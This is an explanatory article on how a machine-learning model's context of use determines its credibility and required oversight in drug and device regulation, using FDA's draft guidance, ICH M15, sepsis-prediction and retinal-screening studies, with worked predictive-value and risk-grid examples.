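# How context of use determines the credibility and required oversight of machine-learning models

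## What do "context of use" and "credibility" mean?

A machine-learning model's context of use is its specific role and scope in answering a stated question, including what other evidence people use with it. Regulators of medicines and medical devices increasingly ask whether a model deserves trust for one job under stated conditions, rather than whether it is good in general. They call this trust credibility. The context of use determines how much evidence a company must produce and how closely people must supervise the model.

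### One model, two jobs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives a hypothetical example in its draft guidance for drug companies, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). Drug A causes a life-threatening reaction in some people. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor, the company responsible for the trial, now proposes a model that predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values. Participants with a low predicted risk would go home after dosing.

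The same model could have a second use, which is not part of FDA's example. Everyone would stay in hospital as before, and nurses would check more often on participants with a high predicted risk. In the first use, a wrong "low risk" prediction puts someone at home, perhaps alone, during a life-threatening reaction. In the second, that person is on a monitored ward, and the error causes at worst some delay. The model's credibility can therefore be judged only for a specified use.

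Suppose the sponsor tries the model on 1,000 participants, 50 of whom later have the reaction.

| | Predicted high risk | Predicted low risk | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the reaction | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Does not have it | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

This table gives four standard measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the reaction whom the model flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the reaction whom the model clears, here 760 of 950, or 80%. The positive predictive value is the chance that a flagged person has the reaction, here 45 in 235, or about 19%. The negative predictive value is the chance that a cleared person does not have the reaction, here 760 in 765, or a little over 99%.

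That last number is probably excellent for the ward. But if the model is used to decide who can go home, five participants in this group would have a life-threatening reaction outside hospital. All four measures are the same for both uses, so even a very good score can't establish on its own that the model is credible for a particular use.

### Where the numbers come from

A trained model is software whose parameters, or internal settings, an algorithm has adjusted using examples called training data. Developers usually build several versions and compare them on a separate set, the tuning data. They then measure the finished model on test data. FDA asks that test data be independent of the training and tuning data, for instance by coming from a different clinical trial or health care system. A model tested on its own training examples may do well only because it has memorised them. Even a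 sound test can become outdated through data drift, a change in the data a model receives in use compared with the data used to develop it.

The word "validation" can confuse readers because different groups use it differently. Many machine-learning engineers use it for the tuning stage, but FDA does not. Engineers who build simulations use it in a third sense, to mean comparing a model's results with real-world observations.

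### The terms of art

An assessment starts with the question of interest, which is the specific question, decision or concern that the model helps to answer. For Drug A, the question is which participants are at low enough risk to do without inpatient monitoring. In FDA's webinar *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), Pras Pathmanathan, a senior scientist at FDA, said the question should be narrow and concern the real world, not the model. For example, "Is the device safe?" is too broad, while "Does the implant resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected loading?" is about right.

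Next, FDA asks the sponsor to describe the context of use by stating what it will model, how people will use the outputs, and whether other information will also help answer the question. For Drug A, the model sorts participants into low-risk and high-risk groups, and its output is the only basis for deciding who goes home. FDA's other example, Drug B, is an injectable medicine in vials, and a model checks images of every vial for the right fill level. The manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, so the model is not the sole basis for releasing the product.

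The other information in a context of use can change the whole assessment. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, an engineering case study, describes two contexts of use for one computer simulation of bone plates. In the first, the simulation alone has to show that a modified plate performs well enough, with no further physical testing. In the second, engineers also test the new plates on the bench, and the decision rests mainly on those tests. Similarly, if the sponsor of Drug A had a doctor also assess each participant, the model's context of use would change even though its code stayed the same.

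FDA's draft defines credibility as trust, established by collecting evidence, in a model's performance for a particular context of use. A sponsor who wants to use the model in a different context therefore has to justify treating it as credible there. Because credibility depends on evidence, a very accurate model that nobody has tested properly has no credibility yet. FDA calls any evidence that could support this trust "credibility evidence."

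The amount of evidence needed depends on model risk, the possibility that a model's output leads to a wrong decision and a bad outcome. FDA assesses this risk by combining model influence (how much the output counts relative to other evidence) and decision consequence (how serious the harm from a wrong decision would be, regardless of the model's role in it).

### Context of use and the legal terms near it

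Context of use is different from two similar legal terms, intended use and intended purpose. In US device law, intended use is the purpose that the people legally responsible for a product's labelling have for it, as their claims and conduct show. It helps determine whether the product is legally a medical device, and FDA notes in the draft that some AI models may be devices for this reason. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, intended purpose is the use that the manufacturer gives for a device on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation. The EU's AI Act defines intended purpose similarly for AI systems but includes the context and conditions of use, which brings the term closer to FDA's context of use.

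The legal terms apply to a product and what its maker says about it, while context of use describes a model's role in a decision. The sponsor of Drug A might never sell its model, but the model would still have a context of use. A product with a single intended use can also have different roles in different decisions. FDA does not always keep to this distinction. In the draft's list of meeting programmes, "intended use" means whatever the sponsor plans to do with the model.

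### Two kinds of oversight, and two kinds of understanding

"Oversight" covers two different activities. In output review, a person checks individual outputs before or after they take effect. For Drug A, a doctor would look at each prediction before the participant leaves. In institutional oversight, the model's owner or a regulator supervises the model as a whole through validation, monitoring, documentation and inspection. For Drug A, the sponsor would keep count of the people it sent home who then fell ill, and an FDA inspector could ask for the records.

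In the draft, FDA asks for oversight in proportion to risk, by which it mostly means the work of the agency, the sponsor and others responsible for the data over the life of the model. It refers to output review separately, as having a "human in the loop". If a context of use includes such a reviewer, FDA wants sponsors to test the person and the model together, not just the model. This is a sensible request because people tend to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong (automation bias), so having a reviewer does not guarantee that errors will be caught.

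Interpretability and explainability are different, though many writers treat them as one thing. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model works from its own structure. A score that adds up points for age and three blood values is highly interpretable. Explainability is the degree to which someone can give reasons for a model's outputs, often with a separate method applied afterwards. For example, a large neural network may have millions of parameters that no one can read, but a second program can estimate which inputs mattered most to a given prediction. That estimate may be wrong, a risk that doesn't arise when the model's own structure is simple enough to read.

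### From engineering simulation to AI

Engineers worked on this problem long before regulators took it up for machine learning. They use simulations to predict how a structure will bend, heat up or break, and they know that every simulation is partly wrong. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), lists the reasons: simplifying assumptions, uncertain input data, and numerical error in solving the equations. Engineers therefore check separately whether the software solves the equations correctly (verification) and whether the results match measurements (validation), then ask whether the accuracy is sufficient for the intended use.

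Around 2010, people in the medical device field began to see a need for a standard way to assess credibility, according to a timeline in Pathmanathan's *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (2024). ASME formed a subcommittee, which produced the V&V 40 standard, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018). Its central rule is that a model's credibility should be in proportion to how much people rely on the model and to the consequences of a wrong decision. The standard lists 13 credibility factors but gives no step-by-step procedure. Arlen Ward, a simulation consultant, described it in ASME's *An Emerging Regulatory Framework for Medical Device Simulation* as a framework for working out how much rigour a given context of use requires.

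FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), its final guidance on computational modelling, adopted the approach and widened it. Pathmanathan explained in the FDA webinar that the standard assumed a company would validate its model with well-controlled bench tests, but companies may also have animal data, clinical data or results for whole populations. To include these, FDA introduced the concept of "credibility evidence" and sorted it into eight categories. The guidance applies to models built on first principles, such as the laws of mechanics, and to the first-principles parts of hybrid models, but not to machine learning.

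FDA's draft of January 2025 applies part of the standard to machine-learning models. In a footnote, FDA acknowledges that the standard was written for physics-based models, and it adopts only the question of interest, the context of use and the assessment of model risk. This choice seems sensible, because those three concepts describe a decision and would apply just as well if the prediction came from an experienced nurse. The standard's detailed tests assume governing equations, which give engineers some reason to trust a simulation in untested conditions. A model learned from data has much less of that support. FDA wrote its own list of the evidence needed, mostly about data, training and testing.

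### The status of the FDA draft

FDA drew on an expert workshop in December 2022, more than 800 comments on a 2023 discussion paper, and experience with over 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023 to write the draft, according to its drug centre's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. The draft covers AI that produces information for regulatory decisions on the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It excludes drug discovery. It also excludes office uses, such as drafting a submission, that do not affect patients, drug quality or study results.

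FDA's page for the guidance labels it "Draft Level 1 Guidance" and "Not for implementation", and no final version had been reported by early December 2026. Leadership changes at the agency have made it harder to predict when the guidance will be finalised. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, had left. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that AI remained a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, the draft's named contact at the drug centre, said it was unclear who was now leading FDA-wide efforts.

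A final version would not be law either. FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking, uses "should" for recommendations, and lets a company take another approach that satisfies the statutes and regulations. Companies still have reason to pay attention, because the agency that wrote the recommendations will also judge their applications. Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". FDA (2026) has applied this to new documents since 16 November and left existing guidance in force as written.

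### The EMA-FDA principles

In January 2026, FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, jointly published ten short principles in *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (EMA, 2026). They cover the whole life of a medicine after discovery, from laboratory studies to manufacturing and safety monitoring. The second principle is that validation, risk mitigation and oversight should be in proportion to the context of use and the model risk, and the fourth is that the context of use should be well defined. Others cover data records, team skills, regular monitoring for problems such as data drift, and plain-language information for users and patients. Under the eighth, companies should assess the complete system, including how people and the AI interact, which is close to FDA's earlier point about human-AI teams.

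The principles matter mainly because they show that the two agencies agree on the same basic idea. They are a foundation for later good-practice rules and impose no new duties. They also define few terms. The agencies name interpretability and explainability without distinguishing them, and describe context of use only as the "role and scope" of a technology, without mentioning other evidence. The word "credibility" does not appear. A company that wants a definition of "model risk" has to look elsewhere, most obviously in FDA's unfinished draft.

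## Why can the same model be credible in one setting and not in another?

A model's measured performance depends on the patients, definitions and working routines of the place where it was tested, as well as on the model itself. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

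Epic reported an area under the curve, or AUROC, of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own patients and found 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. Singh said the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Other things can also change between a test and a hospital ward, the simplest being the share of patients who are ill.

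### How common the condition is

Take a model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and use it on two groups of 1,000 people.

| | 20% have the condition | 1% have the condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with the condition | 200 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 9 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 99 |
| All flagged | 260 | 108 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 8% |

The model makes errors at the same rate in both groups. But the second group has 990 healthy people, and a tenth of them are enough to swamp the nine real cases. The general formula, with prevalence as the share of people who have the condition, is:

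Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For the first group this gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. For the second it gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. The mental arithmetic is quicker with odds. A positive result from this model multiplies the odds of having the condition by 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, so odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, and odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11.

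Negative results become more reliable as the condition gets rarer. A person with a negative result is healthy 97.3% of the time in the first group and 99.9% of the time in the second. But 99% of the second group were healthy to begin with, so a negative result there raises the probability of being healthy only from 99% to 99.9%.

A company could test its model in a specialist clinic, where many patients are ill, then sell it unchanged for general screening and find that most positive results are false.

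In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the second version of Epic's model across 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. For each system, they found the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases and calculated the other measures at that score. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the encounters analysed involved sepsis and specificity was 83%. With these figures, the formula gives a positive predictive value of 13%, matching the researchers' result.

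At MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that serves many poorer patients, only 1.8% of encounters involved sepsis. With Michigan's specificity, the positive predictive value there would have been about 6%. It was actually 20%, because specificity at MetroHealth was 96%. The formula for predictive value still holds, but using Michigan's specificity would have given a large underestimate for MetroHealth.

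### Different patients and equipment

The model also ranked patients better at MetroHealth, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.82 at Michigan. Wong and colleagues suggest that much of the difference comes from the patients. Michigan's data came from a large specialist centre, where patients stay longer and more of them develop sepsis well after arrival. At MetroHealth, 60% of the sepsis cases began in the emergency department. Sepsis is probably easier to pick out in a waiting room where many people have minor injuries than on a ward where nearly everyone has abnormal blood results.

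A comparison within one organisation supports this explanation. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US. Its AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Similarly, the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A high rate of sepsis therefore raises the positive predictive value through the formula, but it often comes with sicker patients, who are harder to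 tell apart.

The variables a model relies on can also be less informative in some settings. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) compared departments within one hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant link with sepsis, but in intensive care only 37.7% did. This gap may partly reflect the number of patients in each department, since small groups produce fewer significant results. Still, scores based on fixed rules performed worse where their variables were more weakly linked to sepsis, while the machine-learning models were less affected.

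A model's credibility also depends on a site's equipment and laboratory routines. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. In the analysis by Wong and colleagues, this rule excluded 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 30.1% at Michigan. If Michigan follows the advice, a cut-off that nominally catches 60% of cases catches about 42% of all cases, because the 60% counts only those with a usable score. A faster laboratory could improve the 42% figure without any change to the model. A new camera can similarly affect an image model's performance by changing the colours or the field of view.

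All these differences can also arise in one hospital over time, as data drift. The inputs may change when a laboratory buys a new analyser, the condition may become rarer, or a new treatment may alter what a blood result means for a patient's prospects. A model can also cause drift in its own data. Suppose an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Under Sepsis-3, the definition most researchers use, those orders are part of what makes a patient count as a sepsis case, so the alert can make itself more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues looked for this effect and found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version went live.

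Dutta and colleagues also checked performance week by week for five and a half months and found no drift. This suggests that changes in patients or equipment did not degrade the model's performance, but clinicians at Mass General Brigham never saw the scores, so the scores could not have affected their behaviour. A hospital that switches the alerts on would have to keep monitoring performance.

### A target that differs from the real one

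A model learns to predict whatever label its developers attach to the training examples. The first version of Epic's sepsis model learned from cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, with onset defined as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Billing practice varies between hospitals, so the label does too. More seriously, a label based on the clinician's action teaches the model to predict when staff will recognise sepsis, though the patients who most need an alert are the ones staff have overlooked. The first version even used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could score well by flagging patients a doctor was already worried about.

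The Michigan team instead used a definition closer to those of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded any score that came after a clinician had intervened. Of 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only 12% of the alerts were correct. Among the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 183, or 7% of all sepsis cases, had not received antibiotics in time. This is probably the most telling number, because these are the patients for whom the alert could have made the biggest difference.

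This study changed the hospital, the definition of sepsis and the timing at once, so it can't show how much of the drop from Epic's figures came from the definition. Work at Mass General Brigham by Dutta and colleagues comes closer, because it checked one set of scores from 198,494 encounters against three definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value at a balanced cut-off |
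| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Medicare quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

Every row uses the same patients and the same model. The model ranks patients best under SEP-1, but its flags are more often right under Sepsis-3, partly because more patients meet that definition. A hospital that wants to improve its Medicare quality scores would have reason to judge the model differently from one that wants to treat patients sooner.

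Epic changed the model after the criticism. The second version, released in 2022, learns from the Sepsis-3 definition and from each health system's own records. When Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, the new one had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. At Mass General Brigham, the new version did just as well under Sepsis-3 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. Its AUROC dropped to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which is often an early sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. The new version may therefore still depend partly on clinicians' suspicions. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

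### A threshold set for other costs

Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which staff act. The right cut-off depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let M be the harm of missing a case and F the harm of acting when there was no need. For a patient with probability p of having the condition, acting is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

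p > F / (F + M)

For Drug A, the hypothetical medicine with a life-threatening reaction, suppose that missing a reaction on the ward is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary check by a nurse. Nurses should then make extra checks on anyone with a risk above 5%. Suppose also that sending home someone who goes on to have the reaction is 999 times as bad as an unnecessary night in hospital. Then only people with a risk below 0.1% should go home. In the earlier table, 5 of the 765 people the model cleared had the reaction, or about 0.7%, which is well below the 5% limit for the ward but far above the 0.1% limit for going home. These harm ratios are invented, but any sponsor would need to choose its own, at least implicitly.

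Epic made a similar point in its reply to the Michigan study. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. This is a fair objection to the number of alerts, but a higher threshold could only have increased the share of cases the model missed, which was already 67%.

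A cut-off chosen at one hospital can also be wrong for another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version, Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 and Emory needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases than Emory did, with no warning from the software. Although the scores run from 0 to 100, they are not probabilities. A score of 60 at Mass General Brigham did not mean a 60% risk, so a hospital has to work out what the scores mean for its own patients before it can use a rule like the one above.

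Even a well-chosen cut-off misses some cases and raises many false alarms. At a cut-off of 9, the model at Mass General Brigham caught 82.4% of Sepsis-3 cases and flagged about a fifth of all encounters, and staff would have had to assess 8.7 patients to find one with sepsis. No cut-off gave a positive predictive value above 50%. Dutta and colleagues concluded that the model was beneficial only where a false alarm does little harm. So it might be good enough to prompt a nurse to check on a patient, but not to trigger treatment on its own.

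### The people and workflow around the model

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. The clinics were using a Google system that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Previously, nurses had sent the photographs to a specialist and waited up to ten weeks for a reply. The system could produce a result in under ten minutes, with accuracy above 90%.

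Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones. But the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Clinics told the affected patients to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which some nurses thought was unnecessary. The clinics also had to send images to a remote server over slow connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., and the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

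A test on clean images would not have revealed these problems, because none of them is a misreading of a photograph. Suppose 100 people with retinopathy come to a clinic, and the system rejects the photographs of 20 and has a sensitivity of 90% on the rest. It correctly flags 72 people and wrongly clears eight. What happens to the other 20 depends on whether they can take time off work and find transport. Rejecting blurred images may well be safer than grading them, but the clinic needs a plan for the people it can't screen.

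Ordinary users can affect a result even more. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten medical scenarios each. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult one of three large language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

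When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action and worse at naming relevant conditions.

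In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, well below their rate when tested alone, partly because users left out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and users added symptoms later in only seven of those. Many users also failed to pick out the right answer when the model had given it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and users' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%.

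Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which participants using them scored below 20%. When language models played the patients, they named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' results were also unrelated to which scenarios people found hard.

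The study ran between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger, so the 34.5% is not an estimate for today's chatbots. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. The difficulty they found lies partly outside the model. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's first words and a usable description of the case. Doctors close that gap by asking questions, and a chatbot may have to do the same.

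An exam can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), researchers gave five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same cases in two forms and asked how urgently the patient needed care. The models were right 63.6% of the time with exam-style prompts and 70.1% with prompts written the way a patient might write. The study tested prompts rather than people using the models, but it suggests that an unrealistic test can underestimate a model as well as overestimate it.

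### Models whose performance carried over

A model does sometimes perform as well in a new setting as in its original one. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 for its second sepsis model at the three health systems that supplied its original training data, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.89 at Mass General Brigham, which had trained the model on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters before testing it. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had also adapted the model to local records. Local training may explain the improvement over the first version, although the four-system study did not compare the adapted model with an unadapted one. Neither study measured whether using the model reduced deaths.

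Thailand's retinal screening programme was another success, despite the trouble in its clinics. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for specialists reading the same images. Specificity was about 95% for both. The study left out patients whose eyes staff could not photograph, and a specialist checked every image as a safeguard. The model could evidently read a usable photograph as well as a specialist, but nurses struggled to get usable photographs and deal with the unusable ones.

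A Google system in India has since performed well at a much larger scale. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from more than 600,000 the system had screened. For severe or worse disease, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The system graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, so none of those patients got an all-clear. Google employees helped write this study and Google part-funded the Thai one, so independent checks would be welcome.

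The retinal systems have some advantages that a sepsis model lacks. The signs of disease are visible in the photograph, and specialists can grade the same photograph, so the training label is close to the real target. The systems also reject poor images, which keeps the inputs similar across clinics. Experts disagree about how to define sepsis, and a sepsis model's inputs depend on what staff choose to measure, which is probably why local training seems so valuable for sepsis models.

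Even when the task is favourable, systems can differ widely in accuracy. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports that the sensitivity of several retinal systems tested for public screening in India ranged from about 60% to 98%, and their specificity from 14% to 96%. A system with 14% specificity wrongly flags 86 of every 100 healthy people. The good results from Google's system therefore don't show that other systems would perform as well, and a health service choosing a different one would need to test it on its own patients.

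## How do regulators rate the risk of using a model for a given task?

A model can fail in many ways when its patients, equipment or users change, and no company can test for all of them. FDA's draft guidance therefore ties the amount of testing to what could go wrong in the task. In the first three of its seven steps, the sponsor describes the decision and rates the risk of using the model for it. In the last four, the sponsor plans and collects evidence, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough and, if not, what to change.

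Regulators rate the risk first because the rating determines how much evidence is enough. The FDA may ask for very little information about some low-risk models, but for a high-risk model it may ask for everything on its list and more, and it expects stricter performance targets.

### From a question to a rating

The sponsor states the question of interest in step 1 and the context of use in step 2, including any other evidence, such as animal studies or clinical trials.

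In step 3, FDA asks for separate ratings of model influence and decision consequence, and model risk rises when either rises. *Context of Use Table*, a one-page template for people who build drug models, tests influence by asking how the decision might change without the model.

FDA says in a footnote that sponsors should judge the consequence of a wrong answer from the question alone, without regard to the context of use. They should consider how severe and how probable the harm would be, but not whether the wrong answer came from a model, a nurse or another source.

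This rule stops sponsors from counting the same safeguard twice. Suppose a sponsor lowers the influence rating because a second test backs up the model. If the sponsor also lowers the consequence rating because that test would catch the model's mistakes, it has counted one test twice. This mistake is easy to make with the wording used by CMAC, a British research centre for medicines manufacturing. CMAC uses the same two factors but describes the second as the consequence "if the model were incorrect", and an incorrect model does less harm when something else may correct it. FDA defines the second factor more clearly, as the harm from a wrong decision.

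Neither rating depends on how accurate the model is, because the sponsor uses model risk to decide how much evidence of accuracy it needs. It can't justify providing less evidence by assuming the accuracy it has yet to demonstrate.

The two ratings form a grid. In the illustrative version below, only the results for Drug A and Drug B come from FDA's worked examples. The others come from scoring each rating as 1 for low, 2 for medium or 3 for high, then adding the two scores. A total of 2 or 3 is low risk, 4 is medium, and 5 or 6 is high.

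| | Low influence | Medium influence | High influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High consequence | Medium (Drug B) | High | High (Drug A) |
| Medium consequence | Low | Medium | High |
| Low consequence | Low | Low | Medium |

### Drug A and Drug B

For Drug A, the model's output is the only basis for deciding which trial participants go home after dosing, so FDA rates the model's influence as high. A participant wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction without access to proper treatment, so the consequence of a wrong decision is also high, which makes the model risk high.

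An AI system checks images of vials of Drug B, an injectable medicine, for correct fill levels. If the system is wrong, underfilled vials could reach patients. A nurse might then be unable to draw up the amount on the label, or combine several vials to make one dose. FDA considers volume critical to the product's quality, so it rates the consequence of an error as high. It rates the model's influence as low because the manufacturer also checks samples from the batch. Together, these ratings make the model risk medium.

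The low influence rating is open to question because measuring a sample of vials can miss rare errors. Suppose the manufacturer measures 20 vials from a batch of 10,000. If a badly set pump underfills half the batch, the sample will almost certainly include an underfilled vial. If only ten scattered vials are underfilled, the chance that the sample includes one is about 2%, so the AI system is practically the only check. FDA gives no batch or sample sizes, and a real manufacturer might have a stronger case. Still, a sponsor that claims low influence should say which of the model's errors its other evidence could catch.

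### Two changes to Drug A

Suppose the sponsor of Drug A adds a laboratory test that uses none of the model's inputs, and participants go home only if both the model and the test clear them. The consequence stays high, because wrongly sending someone home is as dangerous as before, but the model's influence falls because it no longer decides alone. How far it falls is a matter of judgement. If the test and the model count equally, medium influence seems right, and the grid above still gives a high risk. If the decision depends mostly on the test, influence is low and the risk is medium, as for Drug B.

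A second test helps only if its errors differ from the model's. In the earlier example of 1,000 participants, the model cleared 765 people, five of whom later had the reaction. Suppose the laboratory test also catches 90% of reactions and correctly clears 80% of people without one. If its errors are unrelated to the model's, it clears on average 0.5 of those five people and 608 of the other 760. The share of people sent home who have the reaction drops from about 0.7% to 0.08%, just under the 0.1% limit used earlier. But if the test misses the same five people, all five still go home, and the share rises slightly to 0.8% because fewer healthy people go home.

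A doctor's review could also count as other evidence. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026) reports that PhRMA, the trade group for large US drug companies, asked FDA how a human check affects the rating. The answer should depend on how many of the model's errors the doctor would catch. The National Health Council, which brings together US patient organisations, wants clinicians or regulators to be able to override a model in high-consequence uses such as sorting patients by risk. On that view, the sponsor's original plan for Drug A would be hard to accept however accurate the model was.

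If the model decides alone, as in the original plan, but the reaction is a rash that clears up within a day, influence stays high and consequence drops to low. The grid gives a medium risk, which seems too cautious. The model's weight in the decision hardly matters when a wrong decision does almost no harm, so the sponsor could fairly argue for a low rating.

### ASME V&V 40 and ICH M15

Drug regulators have also adopted the two-factor rating from ASME's V&V 40 standard in a second, already final document, the M15 guideline. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and industry associations agree common rules for medicines, adopted it on 29 January 2026. It took effect in the EU on 23 July (European Medicines Agency, *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development*, 2026). In the US, FDA announced it in June as final, non-binding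 guidance (*M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development*, 2026). According to RAPS's *ICH adopts M15 guideline*, the final text differs little from the November 2024 draft, apart from some revised definitions.

M15 covers computer modelling and simulation, including machine learning, that produces evidence for drug development. Some sponsors of machine-learning models can therefore already use a final version of the risk rating, while FDA's guidance on AI is still a draft.

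Under M15, developers rate influence, consequence and risk as low, medium or high, and justify every rating in writing. If a decision rests on the model alone, influence is generally high. The harm from a wrong decision can come from a medicine that doesn't work or from one that injures people. Developers consider how severe the harm would be and how likely a wrong decision is to cause it.

M15 defines influence as the "intended weight" of the model's results. This makes sense for a plan, but staff may later rely on the model more than planned, and its real influence would then be higher than its rating.

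The guideline is vague about how to rate risk when the ratings for influence and consequence differ. The European Medicines Agency writes that the risk rating "may be driven by the most influential of the two items". A model with low influence and high consequence, like the one for Drug B, could therefore be rated high or low risk, depending on which item prevails. FDA chose medium. The same two ratings could lead to quite different demands for evidence, although the developer would have to explain the choice.

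M15 also includes a rating for model impact, which FDA's AI draft lacks. Model impact is how far the modelling departs from what regulators normally expect. It is high, for example, when a company wants to use a simulation in place of a trial that regulators usually require. Impact is separate from model risk, so a proposal can be low-risk and still very unusual. A company with such a proposal has good reason to talk to regulators early.

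### The faults of risk matrices

Low, medium and high are ordinal ratings, meaning they give an order but no distances. They don't show whether the step from low to medium is as large as the step from medium to high, so adding up scores, as the grid above does, has no firm basis. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing such ratings with real quantities and probability distributions.

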